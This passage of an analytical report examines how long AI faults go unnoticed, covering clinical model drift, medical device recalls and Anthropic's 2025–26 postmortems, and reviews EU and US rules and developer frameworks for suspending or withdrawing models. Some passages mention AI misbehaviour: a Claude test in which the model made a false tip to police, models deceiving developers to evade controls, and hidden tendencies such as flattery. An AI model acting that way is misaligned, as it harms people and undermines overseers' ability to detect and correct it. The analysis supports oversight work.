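n = [ (z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]².

Here p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one. The value of z₁ depends on how often the reviewer will accept a false alarm, and is 1.645 for 5% of tests. The value of z₂ depends on how likely the test should be to notice a real fall, and is 0.84 for 80%. With error rates of 10% and 15%,

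n = [ (1.645 × 0.300 + 0.84 × 0.357) / 0.05 ]² ≈ 250.

| Fall in accuracy | Chance of noticing | False alarms per test | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | 80% | 5% | 250 |
| 90% to 85% | 90% | 5% | 360 |
| 90% to 85% | 80% | 0.1% | 600 |
| 90% to 89% | 80% | 5% | 5,700 |

A reviewer who tests every week may well want the stricter false-alarm rate, because at 5% a stable model would set off two or three alarms a year. The table assumes that the old accuracy is known exactly. If it was estimated from a sample, the reviewer needs about 540 cases from before the fall in accuracy and 540 from after it to have an 80% chance of noticing the fall.

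Collecting enough confirmed cases to detect a fall in performance can take months or years. If a clinic can check 20 cases a week and each diagnosis takes eight weeks to confirm, collecting 250 results takes about 20 weeks. If the fall affects only a tenth of patients and the clinic picks cases at random, it needs about 2,500 cases to get 250 from that group, which would take more than two years. Checking extra cases from small groups shortens the wait, but only if the clinic chooses the right groups.

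### Clinical models over time

Few studies have followed medical models for long periods in use. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their alarm thresholds. The study tracked how well the models ranked patients by risk and how well they were calibrated. The AUROC measures ranking as the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who does not, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match real frequencies. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means that the predictions are too extreme.

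| What the model predicts | Wait for true outcome | AUROC before use, in first six months, and later | Calibration slope at the same times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 1–3 days | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 2–8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 7–30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

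After six months, the ranking ability of the intensive care and sepsis models had barely changed, but their calibration had already worsened. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have seen little wrong, even though doctors use the predicted risk itself to decide whom to treat. The scan model lost more of its ranking ability, so monitoring calibration alone would not have been enough either.

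Kopanitsa also found a warning sign that a hospital can see the same day, without waiting for outcomes. Before calibration slipped, or at the same time, more of the models' inputs were missing or late, such as laboratory results that were still pending when the model ran. Missing and late inputs were also more closely associated with the decline than changes in the patients' demographics were, so they are worth monitoring, though a model can also go wrong when its inputs are complete. Because Kopanitsa used old records, the study shows when each model declined but not when staff noticed.

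The US Veterans Health Administration provides a much larger case. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied 7.2 million veterans and an algorithm that estimates each person's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the share who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms.

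Overall accuracy was 89.87% in both years, calculated by adding up the correct classifications that Kolla and colleagues report. In the later year, the algorithm correctly flagged fewer patients who became ill but correctly passed over more who stayed well, and the two changes cancelled out.

The algorithm itself probably had not got much worse, though. Hospital stays and deaths fell from 3.8% of patients to 3.0% over the period, mostly during the COVID-19 pandemic. The cutoff always flags about a tenth of patients, so when fewer of them have these outcomes, more of the flags are wrong. In 2016 the algorithm flagged about 48% of the patients who went on to have the outcome. If it had flagged the same proportion in 2020, the share of correct flags would still have dropped to about 14.4%. So nearly all of the decline came from the lower rate of hospital stays and deaths, but staff who relied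 on the flags were still worse off.

Kolla and colleagues published their paper in August 2025, more than four years after the last outcomes in their data. The health service may have noticed the change much sooner.

### Where the 91% figure comes from

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) is the source of the figure, often repeated in articles about drift, that 91% of AI models get worse with time. The study used simulated deployments on past data and did not examine any system in use. The researchers paired 32 datasets with four standard types of model, including a simple linear regression and a small neural network. For each of the 128 pairs, they ran 20,000 simulations, in which they trained the model on one year of data and tested it on data from a randomly chosen later date. They compared the error on the later data with the error at the time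 of training, and saw degradation in 91% of the pairs.

The pairs were far from representative of AI systems. Of the 32 datasets, 15 were flight delays at different US airports and 11 were the prices of different stocks. The rest covered the weather in Basel and waiting times at four clinics. None of the models was a language model. The 91% figure also does not measure how large the declines were, and some of the models that Vela and colleagues describe stayed accurate for years. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review for pathologists, rightly warns that the figure does not estimate how many pathology tools will degrade.

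The same experiments showed that decline could be sudden. On one dataset, the neural network worked well for about a year and then quickly got worse, while the linear model stayed accurate. Vela and colleagues had chosen data without abrupt changes, so a hospital or airline that monitored only its incoming data could have missed the neural network's decline.

### Recalls of medical devices

Recalls are one of the few public records of faults in AI products. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recall database for 950 AI devices that the agency had cleared. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). The most common cause, in 109 recalls, was an error in diagnosis or measurement. By late November 2024, 108 of the recalls were still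 unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices cleared through the same route. This is a share of recalls rather than of devices, and one device could have many recalls. Lee and colleagues estimate that 3.4% of devices had a recall within a year and 8.2% within five years.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. An earlier paper, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reports a median of 1.2 years, but it covers the same 903 devices and 43 recalls, so it is not independent evidence.

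The median of 458 days runs from the FDA's authorisation of a device to its recall, so it doesn't measure how long a fault stayed hidden. A fault introduced by a software update a week before the recall would count the same as one present from the first day. The median also leaves out any fault that nobody had found by August 2024, which makes it shorter. Many of the faults may have had nothing to do with AI. Twenty-nine of the 43 recalled devices combined software with physical equipment, and manufacturers had recalled 12% of such devices, compared with 2% of those that were software alone.

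The low overall rate is hard to interpret because, as with the clean records of steam generator welds, either the devices work well or few people are checking. Ren and colleagues searched American and European databases and found no problem reports for 826 of the 903 devices. The second explanation is hard to dismiss, since Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. Lee and colleagues add that a manufacturer may fix a fault with an ordinary software update that nobody labels a recall.

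### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

The best public evidence on how long faults go unseen in general-purpose AI comes from Anthropic's account of its own mistakes. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models. The faults made some of the models' answers worse.

On 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers meant for a coming version that could take much longer inputs. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally misrouted more requests. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated trouble while others saw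 nothing unusual. Engineers released a fix on 4 September, but it didn't reach every cloud service that offers Claude until 18 September.

On 25 August, a wrong setting on one type of server began to raise the probability of words that should have been unlikely. English answers could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and computer code could contain obvious errors. Engineers reversed the change on 2 September.

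Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word and choosing among the most likely. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely word sometimes dropped out of the calculation, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote this part of the code, believed they had removed the cause, and took the workaround out. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. With it gone, the compiler fault could produce completely wrong lists of likely words. Whether the fault appeared depended on what else the chip was doing, and even on whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on. They reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, and for Opus 3 on 12 September after noticing user complaints consistent with the fault. They never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed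 the change there too, a sensible precaution because it had little downside.

Users noticed the problem before Anthropic's tests detected it. Complaints began in early August, but staff could not distinguish them from the usual ones until late that month, when they had become frequent enough to prompt an investigation. The delay is partly understandable, because complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded, as Willison remarks in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. But when complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not at first connect the increase with that day's traffic change.

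Anthropic says its benchmarks missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. It also says that privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations users had not reported, and that symptoms varied between platforms, so the reports didn't point to one cause.

The fault was also hard to detect statistically. Anthropic did not say how much worse the misrouted answers were, but if their accuracy was 70% instead of 90%, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.16 percentage points, because only 0.8% of requests were affected. By the formula above, a random sample would need about 220,000 graded answers to have an 80% chance of showing the fall. A sample taken only from the misconfigured servers would need about 20. Sorting results by server would therefore have helped far more than enlarging an ordinary benchmark.

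Anthropic's remedies partly follow this logic. It promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems, where routing errors can show up, and developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones. It also added a check for unexpected characters, which doesn't require graded answers.

Anthropic's announcement that the problem was over was nearly premature. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company added Opus 3 to the list of affected models at 18:30 on 12 September, ten minutes before announcing that it had found the causes and dealt with each of them.

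### A second report in April 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published a comparable account of the three changes to Claude Code. The table lists both sets of faults. For the missing words, it uses the date of the first model's rollback.

| Fault | Start | First fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
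| Missing words | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9 or 10 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Lost record of reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Limits on answer length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

These are times to repair, so in most cases the fault was discovered somewhat earlier. The longest case was hardly an unseen fault, because Anthropic deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster, and told users so. Its own tests had already shown slightly worse results. Anthropic then took 34 days to accept that users disliked the trade-off.

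The other two changes in 2026 caused faults that the company failed to detect at first. The bug that kept deleting the model's reasoning escaped notice partly because two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. One of them suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The length limits had passed several weeks of internal testing. One test showed a 3% drop only when engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the instructions at a time.

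The better tests promised in 2025 did not prevent a second round of complaints, but the comparison is a little unfair because the 2025 faults were in the servers, while the 2026 faults were in the Claude Code product, which needs its own tests. When engineers later gave the faulty code and enough of the surrounding code to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, it found the bug that human and automated reviewers had missed, though its predecessor did not. This result is encouraging, but it covers a single bug that the engineers already knew was there.

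A company that relies on users to find faults can lose both customers and fault reports. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and others felt Anthropic had dismissed their complaints. Customers who leave or decide that reporting is pointless stop supplying the reports that Anthropic says helped it find the faults.

Microsoft's records suggest that other companies also depend on people to detect faults. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) compares incidents in the company's generative AI services with those in its other cloud services. People, rather than automatic monitors, detected 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of the others. False alarms were also more common, at 11.0% against 3.8%. The AI incidents took about 70% longer to bring under control, partly because reports from people often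 went to the wrong team first. Microsoft does not disclose the units of time it used, so the times cannot be converted into hours or days.

### Faults that nobody has found or published

Companies choose which faults to describe. Anthropic says it does not usually share this much technical detail about its systems and made an exception because of the scope and complexity of the problems. Its two reports therefore probably cover unusually visible faults. They are also not evidence that its models break more often than those of companies that publish nothing.

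The larger gap is that a fault enters the record only after somebody finds it, which makes discovery look faster than it is. Suppose that 100 faults begin on the same day, and that 50 are easy to find and 50 are hard. The easy ones take two weeks to find on average, and the hard ones take five years. After one year, people will have found nearly all of the easy faults but only about nine of the hard ones. The median time to discovery among the recorded faults will be under two weeks, while about 41 faults are still undiscovered.

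The faults in the Claude reports were mostly easy to notice because they annoyed people. Thai characters in an English sentence are hard to miss, and a programmer soon notices when an assistant is forgetful. Users are much less likely to complain about a model that flatters them or gives a wrong answer that sounds right. They may never see a harmful tendency that appears only in response to a rare request, so the four to 34 days in Anthropic's reports are a poor guide to how long such a tendency would last.

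A developer could measure part of this delay directly with the method used in the blind trials. It could add faulty answers of known kinds to the answers its monitors check, without warning the monitoring team or showing the faulty answers to users, and record how long each kind takes to find. This would not measure how long users take to notice faults, and users found most of the faults described here.

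## Rules for suspending an AI system and for skipping repeat tests

Anthropic decided for itself when to undo the changes that had made Claude worse. Laws govern who must act on a suspected fault in AI used for hiring, medicine or driving, and how much evidence they need. The EU's AI Act covers many kinds of AI, while US law mostly regulates AI product by product.

| Rule | Who decides | What they must have reason to believe | How the system returns to use |
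|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | The company that developed the system | It breaks the Act's rules | The company fixes the breach |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The organisation using it | Normal use may pose an unacceptable risk | The article sets no test |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | A national authority | It presents a risk and, after an evaluation, breaks the rules | The company fixes the breach |
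| US medical device recall order | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | It would probably cause serious harm or death | The manufacturer corrects the device |
| US vehicle recall | The manufacturer or the federal road safety agency | It has a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk | The manufacturer repairs it |
| California driverless permit | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles | The vehicles are not safe on public roads | The department accepts the correction |

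### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The Act's main duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores people for credit or controls a safety function in a machine. The Act calls the developer of a system its provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. Withdrawing a system stops further supply, while recalling it also takes it away from existing users.

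Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. The Act's definition of risk comes from EU product law, under which a product presents a risk if it could do more harm than is reasonable and acceptable. A hospital therefore doesn't have to wait for an injury. If its sepsis model's predictions no longer match what happens to patients, that could be reason enough to stop using it.

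Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lives. It doesn't specify how far performance may fall before somebody must act, and Rao and colleagues found the same gap in practice.

The reporting duty in Article 73 depends on harm. A provider must report a serious incident, which the Act defines as a malfunction that leads to a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. The provider does not have to report a hidden fault that has not yet caused such harm. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, falling to 10 for a death and two for the most widespread incidents.

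Article 79 lets national authorities act earlier. An authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk must evaluate it. If the system breaks the rules, the authority gives the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company fails to act, the authority can restrict or withdraw the system. Another article covers high-risk systems that follow the rules but are still dangerous.

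Under the AI Act, the authority needs only a suspicion to start an evaluation, and it can demand documents and training data while the system stays in use. This puts it in a better position than the NRC was in at Davis-Besse, where the agency wanted proof that nobody could get while the reactor ran. Access to training data made a large difference in the audit of a model with a hidden objective, so the power to demand that data could matter as much as the power to withdraw a system.

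### Which EU rules apply now

Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 20 and 26. These sections will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI safety components in regulated products.

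Articles 72, 73 and 79 are in a later chapter, which was due to apply from August 2026. But Articles 72 and 73 concern only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the provisions that define "high-risk", so these two articles probably have little effect for now. Article 79 covers any AI system that presents a risk, but until the main duties begin, an authority has far fewer rules to check a system against.

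According to Loyens & Loeff, the delay was meant to allow technical standards and support to be ready before enforcement starts. That is a good practical reason, as the pandemic was for postponing steam generator inspections in 2020, but it is not evidence that the systems are safe in the meantime. Reactor operators must forecast what could go wrong during a delay, but nobody required providers to do so for the period before 2027.

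The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. The exemption makes sense for defects introduced by an update, but not for drift, which can make an unchanged system unreliable.

The postponement does not cover general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. The European Commission can evaluate such a model, ask its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a provider that refuses. These powers date from August 2026. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that would use them, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendments expanded the office's enforcement role.

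### Recalls and permits in the United States

The FDA can order a manufacturer to stop distributing a medical device, and tell hospitals to stop using it, if there is a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death. After offering the manufacturer a hearing, it can extend the order to a full recall. It rarely needs to, because manufacturers usually recall faulty devices themselves.

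The test concerns future harm, so the FDA doesn't have to wait until a patient is injured. Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause serious harm. But somebody has to notice the malfunction first, and few AI healthcare tools come with a plan for monitoring them after release.

The FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan for updates along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, such as retraining the model on scans from a new type of machine. It also explains how it will test each change and what result counts as a pass, and it assesses the risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but any change outside the plan may need one.

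Such a plan resembles the rules for steam generator tubes, because the company and the regulator agree on the test before anyone knows the result. It is a sensible way to avoid repeating a full review for every small update. Its weakness is that only a change to the device triggers it, and the four hospital models that Kopanitsa followed declined even though nobody changed them.

In September 2025 the FDA, which had already cleared about a thousand AI devices, asked for public comment on how to measure their performance in real use, including what should trigger a closer look and how manufacturers should respond. The request set no binding requirements.

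Federal law requires a manufacturer to recall vehicles, including driverless cars, that have a safety defect, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses. Courts have usually looked for a significant number of failures as proof of a defect. This standard suits mechanical parts, which fail one at a time, better than software, because one failure that engineers can reproduce shows that every car running the same program has the fault.

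A federal recall also doesn't necessarily take a car off the road. Companies often fix software faults by updating their cars remotely.

In California, a company needs a state permit to test or operate cars without a driver, and the Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend that permit immediately if public safety requires it, as it did with the operator Cruise in October 2023. The company can ask for a hearing afterwards, but the suspension lasts until the department is satisfied that the company has corrected the problem. A delay in finding the cause therefore prolongs the suspension, just as a delay in EDF's safety case kept a Hunterston reactor shut.

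US law has no comparable permit for general-purpose models. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't let the state suspend a model. Three of its four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This is a rare legal trigger that fits a hidden fault, although the developer still has to detect the deception.

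### What would make a developer withdraw a model

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is an early plan for acting on faults after release. It sets out four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery. A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), lists the corrections available to a developer: restricting certain users, limiting how often people may use the model, removing a capability or feature, forbidding some uses, or shutting the model down. It recommends setting thresholds for these steps and supporting them with continuous monitoring.

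This is close to the airline instructions that Nowlan and Heap describe, in which each finding has a consequence. O'Brien and colleagues also discuss reasons a company might hesitate, including damage to its business and difficulty coordinating with others.

Developers have since adopted many of these measures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes an incident response plan with procedures for judging severity, containing the problem and finding its cause. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists monitoring, account moderation and user verification among its safeguards. But neither framework, nor Anthropic's, specifies a finding that would lead the company to withdraw a model people already use.

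OpenAI comes closest to stating a condition for suspending a system. It will not release a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable. When it considers the risks acceptable, it records why, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. In its framework, OpenAI does not publish those conditions or say what it would do if one occurred. If it did both, the conditions could work like the limit on cracked bricks at Hunterston.

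Google DeepMind requires an internal governance body to accept the remaining risk before release, and says it may update its assessment based on later monitoring. It may also consider whether another company's model is just as capable but has weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add less risk. That reasoning has some force for misuse, since a criminal can use the other model instead, but less for a harmful tendency in the model itself, because people who use Google's model are exposed to its faults whatever competitors sell.

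Anthropic has moved away from a fixed rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), instead commits the company to a risk report every three to six months that covers every publicly deployed model and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision, and the board and the company's trust must also approve if the argument relies heavily on comparisons with competitors.

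The policy still commits Anthropic to delays, but only for models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic clearly led the field, it would delay such a model until it had a strong safety case. It would also delay if it had strong evidence that all competitors with such models could show they had contained the risk, and its own protections were weaker. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

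Anthropic justifies this by arguing that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies will set the pace. This argument is serious when applied to training new models, but weaker when applied to a fault in a model already in use. In that case, the developer can return to last month's version and lose little of its lead, unless the older version has the same fault.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is more explicit. Companies that sign it, including all three of these developers, agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its systemic risks are no longer acceptable. But each company writes its own criteria for "acceptable", so the strictness of the commitment depends on those criteria and on the Commission's willingness to challenge them.

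### When a new version can skip a full evaluation

Developers release new versions so often that fully evaluating each one would be slow and might take staff away from harder tests. All three frameworks therefore let developers rely on earlier evaluations for some versions.

| Framework | When a new analysis is due | What the company compares the model with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | On releasing a significantly more capable model, besides the regular reports | All models whose risks it has publicly analysed |
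| OpenAI | When events materially undermine the earlier assessment, with a decision every six months on updating the report | The model as last reported, or a similarly safe one |
| Google DeepMind | When a gain in capability could also undermine the earlier assessment | The last version to have had the full assessment |

After further training a model, Google DeepMind does a quick check to decide whether the new version needs a full assessment. It looks at the version's size, origins, types of input and scores on general benchmarks. A new full assessment is due only if the model has gained meaningful capability and the company believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Comparing each version with the last fully assessed one is a good rule, because ten successive improvements of 10% could each look minor compared with the previous version but together make the model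 about 2.6 times as capable.

Under OpenAI's framework, the company can skip the six-month update to a report on one of its most capable models if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU code.

The second reason resembles waiting for a planned refuelling. It assumes that the new model will arrive on time, but GPT-6.1 Astra did not. Making the update due immediately if the launch is delayed would be a sensible addition.

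For the third reason, the EU code compares a model with a "safe reference model". The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must have no known difference that would increase the risk. A model that qualifies can also skip evaluation by independent outsiders.

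Usually, a reference model must have been through the full assessment process. But a model that was on the market before the code's publication in July 2025 can qualify without completing that process if the company knows enough about the model and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

Anthropic may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Its regular reports must still cover every public model, so a series of small updates cannot postpone the next report indefinitely.

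### How these exemptions compare with an engineering deferral

At Millstone, the NRC accepted a longer interval between inspections because it had a forecast of how fast cracks would grow. The AI exemptions are based instead on a new model's similarity to an older one. The FAA also relied on similarity when it ordered inspections of the Boeing 737 MAX, but it was extending an inspection to an aircraft with no known cracks, whereas AI developers use similarity to skip a test. Similarity to an older model is reassuring only if the older model's tests were good enough to show that it is sound.

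The frameworks also measure similarity mainly by capability. This is reasonable for a risk such as helping someone build a weapon, because a model without the relevant capability can't help much. But capability is a poor guide to learned tendencies, since two versions with identical benchmark scores can differ in how readily they flatter users or get around a restriction.

Suppose each update has a 2% chance of introducing a harmful tendency that persists in later versions, and benchmarks never reveal it. After ten updates, the chance that the model has at least one such tendency is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If the developer fully evaluated every update, found 58% of the tendencies (the best tool's rate in *AuditBench*) and removed them, the chance would be about 8%.

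One full evaluation after the tenth update would also bring it down to about 8%, if that evaluation had the same 58% chance of finding each tendency. Skipping the nine earlier evaluations would therefore leave the final model no worse, but users would have been exposed to the faults for longer. This supports allowing exemptions between full evaluations as long as the next one has a fixed deadline, like the maximum interval between inspections of steam generator tubes.

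In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). It extended the interval between evaluations to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed work. It also disclosed that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

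Extending a deadline just after missing it looks bad, but fewer and better inspections can be an improvement. If faults appear at random times, inspections are T months apart and each has an independent chance p of finding a given fault, the average time to discovery is

T × (1/p − ½).

With tests every three months and a 30% chance that each one detects a failure, the average time from the start of a failure to its detection is 8.5 months. Testing every six months shortens that time if the longer interval raises the chance of detection above about 52%. If the chance was already 50%, it would have to rise above 80%. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but nobody can check it because the company published no detection rate for either timetable.

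The trend in the evidence is also different. For steam generator tubes, decades of accumulated results justified longer intervals between inspections. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached an important threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it wanted. It responded by promising a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That was the right direction, because weaker evidence should lead to more checks.

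Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. If a model reaches an alert threshold but still seems far from the danger, the company may move the threshold. EDF did much the same when it raised the limit on cracked bricks at Hunterston, but the reactor stayed shut while an outside regulator examined the case. Google makes the decision internally. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

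Google's framework promises periodic assessments of the risk that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. These begin once the model is able enough to understand its situation and get around basic oversight, and they do not depend on further gains in capability. Of these rules, this is the closest to continued sampling of welds, although the framework sets no interval.

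### Proposals for power to block a model

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for laws that would take some of these decisions away from developers. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 30 November he published a more detailed outline, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises:

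- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent safety tests, with government power to block unsafe models
- outside evaluators inside companies, with access like an employee's
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to develop its successor
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before going further.

The government would be able to block training as well as releases, so it could intervene much earlier than under EU or US product rules, which mostly deal with systems already on sale. This would also reverse the burden of proof seen at Davis-Besse, because the developer would have to make its case before starting.

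The waiting period would give people time to find faults. Anthropic fixed the six faults in its public reports within 34 days, so 60 to 90 days would probably be long enough for similar faults, if enough people used the model during that time. The wait would be much less useful for finding a tendency that only rare requests trigger.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders would shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, while businesses with many small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

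The objection is strong against any rule that would require audits of every small model. Anthropic also says it already does much of what Amodei proposes, so the law would cost it less than a competitor starting from nothing. But lawmakers can limit the rules to the most capable models or the largest companies. One bill before Congress, the Frontier Act, bases its audits on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The exemption would carry a risk because, as VandeHei and Allen note, a small model that anyone can download and modify may be dangerous too. Whether Anthropic would benefit is a separate question from whether outside tests would find faults that its own tests miss.

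Other critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. The blogger thezvi supports independent audits in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but doubts they would have consequences. A company could satisfy the wording of a reporting rule without being candid, and he asks who would decide whether a risk report was good enough. The embedded evaluators are a partial answer, but in his view the companies have not yet given them the full access they promised.

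The proposed powers also differ in the evidence they would require. Under the Frontier Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". That wording suits an emergency, but a regulator who suspected a hidden tendency could rarely show that disaster was imminent.

A draft bill from Anthropic sets a more workable test. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the company wants the Commerce Department to be able to seek a federal court order against a model that is dangerously capable and poorly safeguarded, supported by an independent evaluator's findings. The department could act without waiting for harm or proving that harm was near. It would still need an evaluator able to recognise inadequate safeguards and a court able to decide before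 the model was in wide use.

A third proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to suspend them or shut them down. It would not settle when to do so, but it would remove the lack of a shutdown mechanism as an excuse for delay. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these measures.

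## AI systems that were paused, rolled back or kept running

Few laws specify when to stop a suspect AI system, so hospitals, companies and occasionally a regulator have decided case by case. Six decisions between 2020 and 2026 have enough public documentation to compare.

| System | First sign of trouble | Delay before action | Who decided | What stopped | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
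| Sepsis alerts in Michigan, 2020 | Nurses reported too many alerts | 3 to 4 weeks after the first COVID-19 patient | The hospital | The alerts | Left to the hospital |
| Cruise's driverless cars, 2023 | A car dragged a pedestrian | 22 days | California's vehicle regulator | Driverless operation in the state | The regulator is satisfied the cars are safe |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Testers felt uneasy before release | 3 days after release | OpenAI | The update | New checks before later launches |
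| Waymo's cars near school buses, 2025–26 | A car passed a stopped bus | About 8 weeks to the main software fix | Waymo | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Claude's internal tests, 2026 | A false tip to the police | 72 days to find it, 11 more to announce a general cutoff | Anthropic | Live internet access | Monitoring reliably catches such behaviour |
| Anthropic's next model, 2026 | None | None | Anthropic | The start of training | The company is satisfied with its safety progress |

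### Too many sepsis alerts

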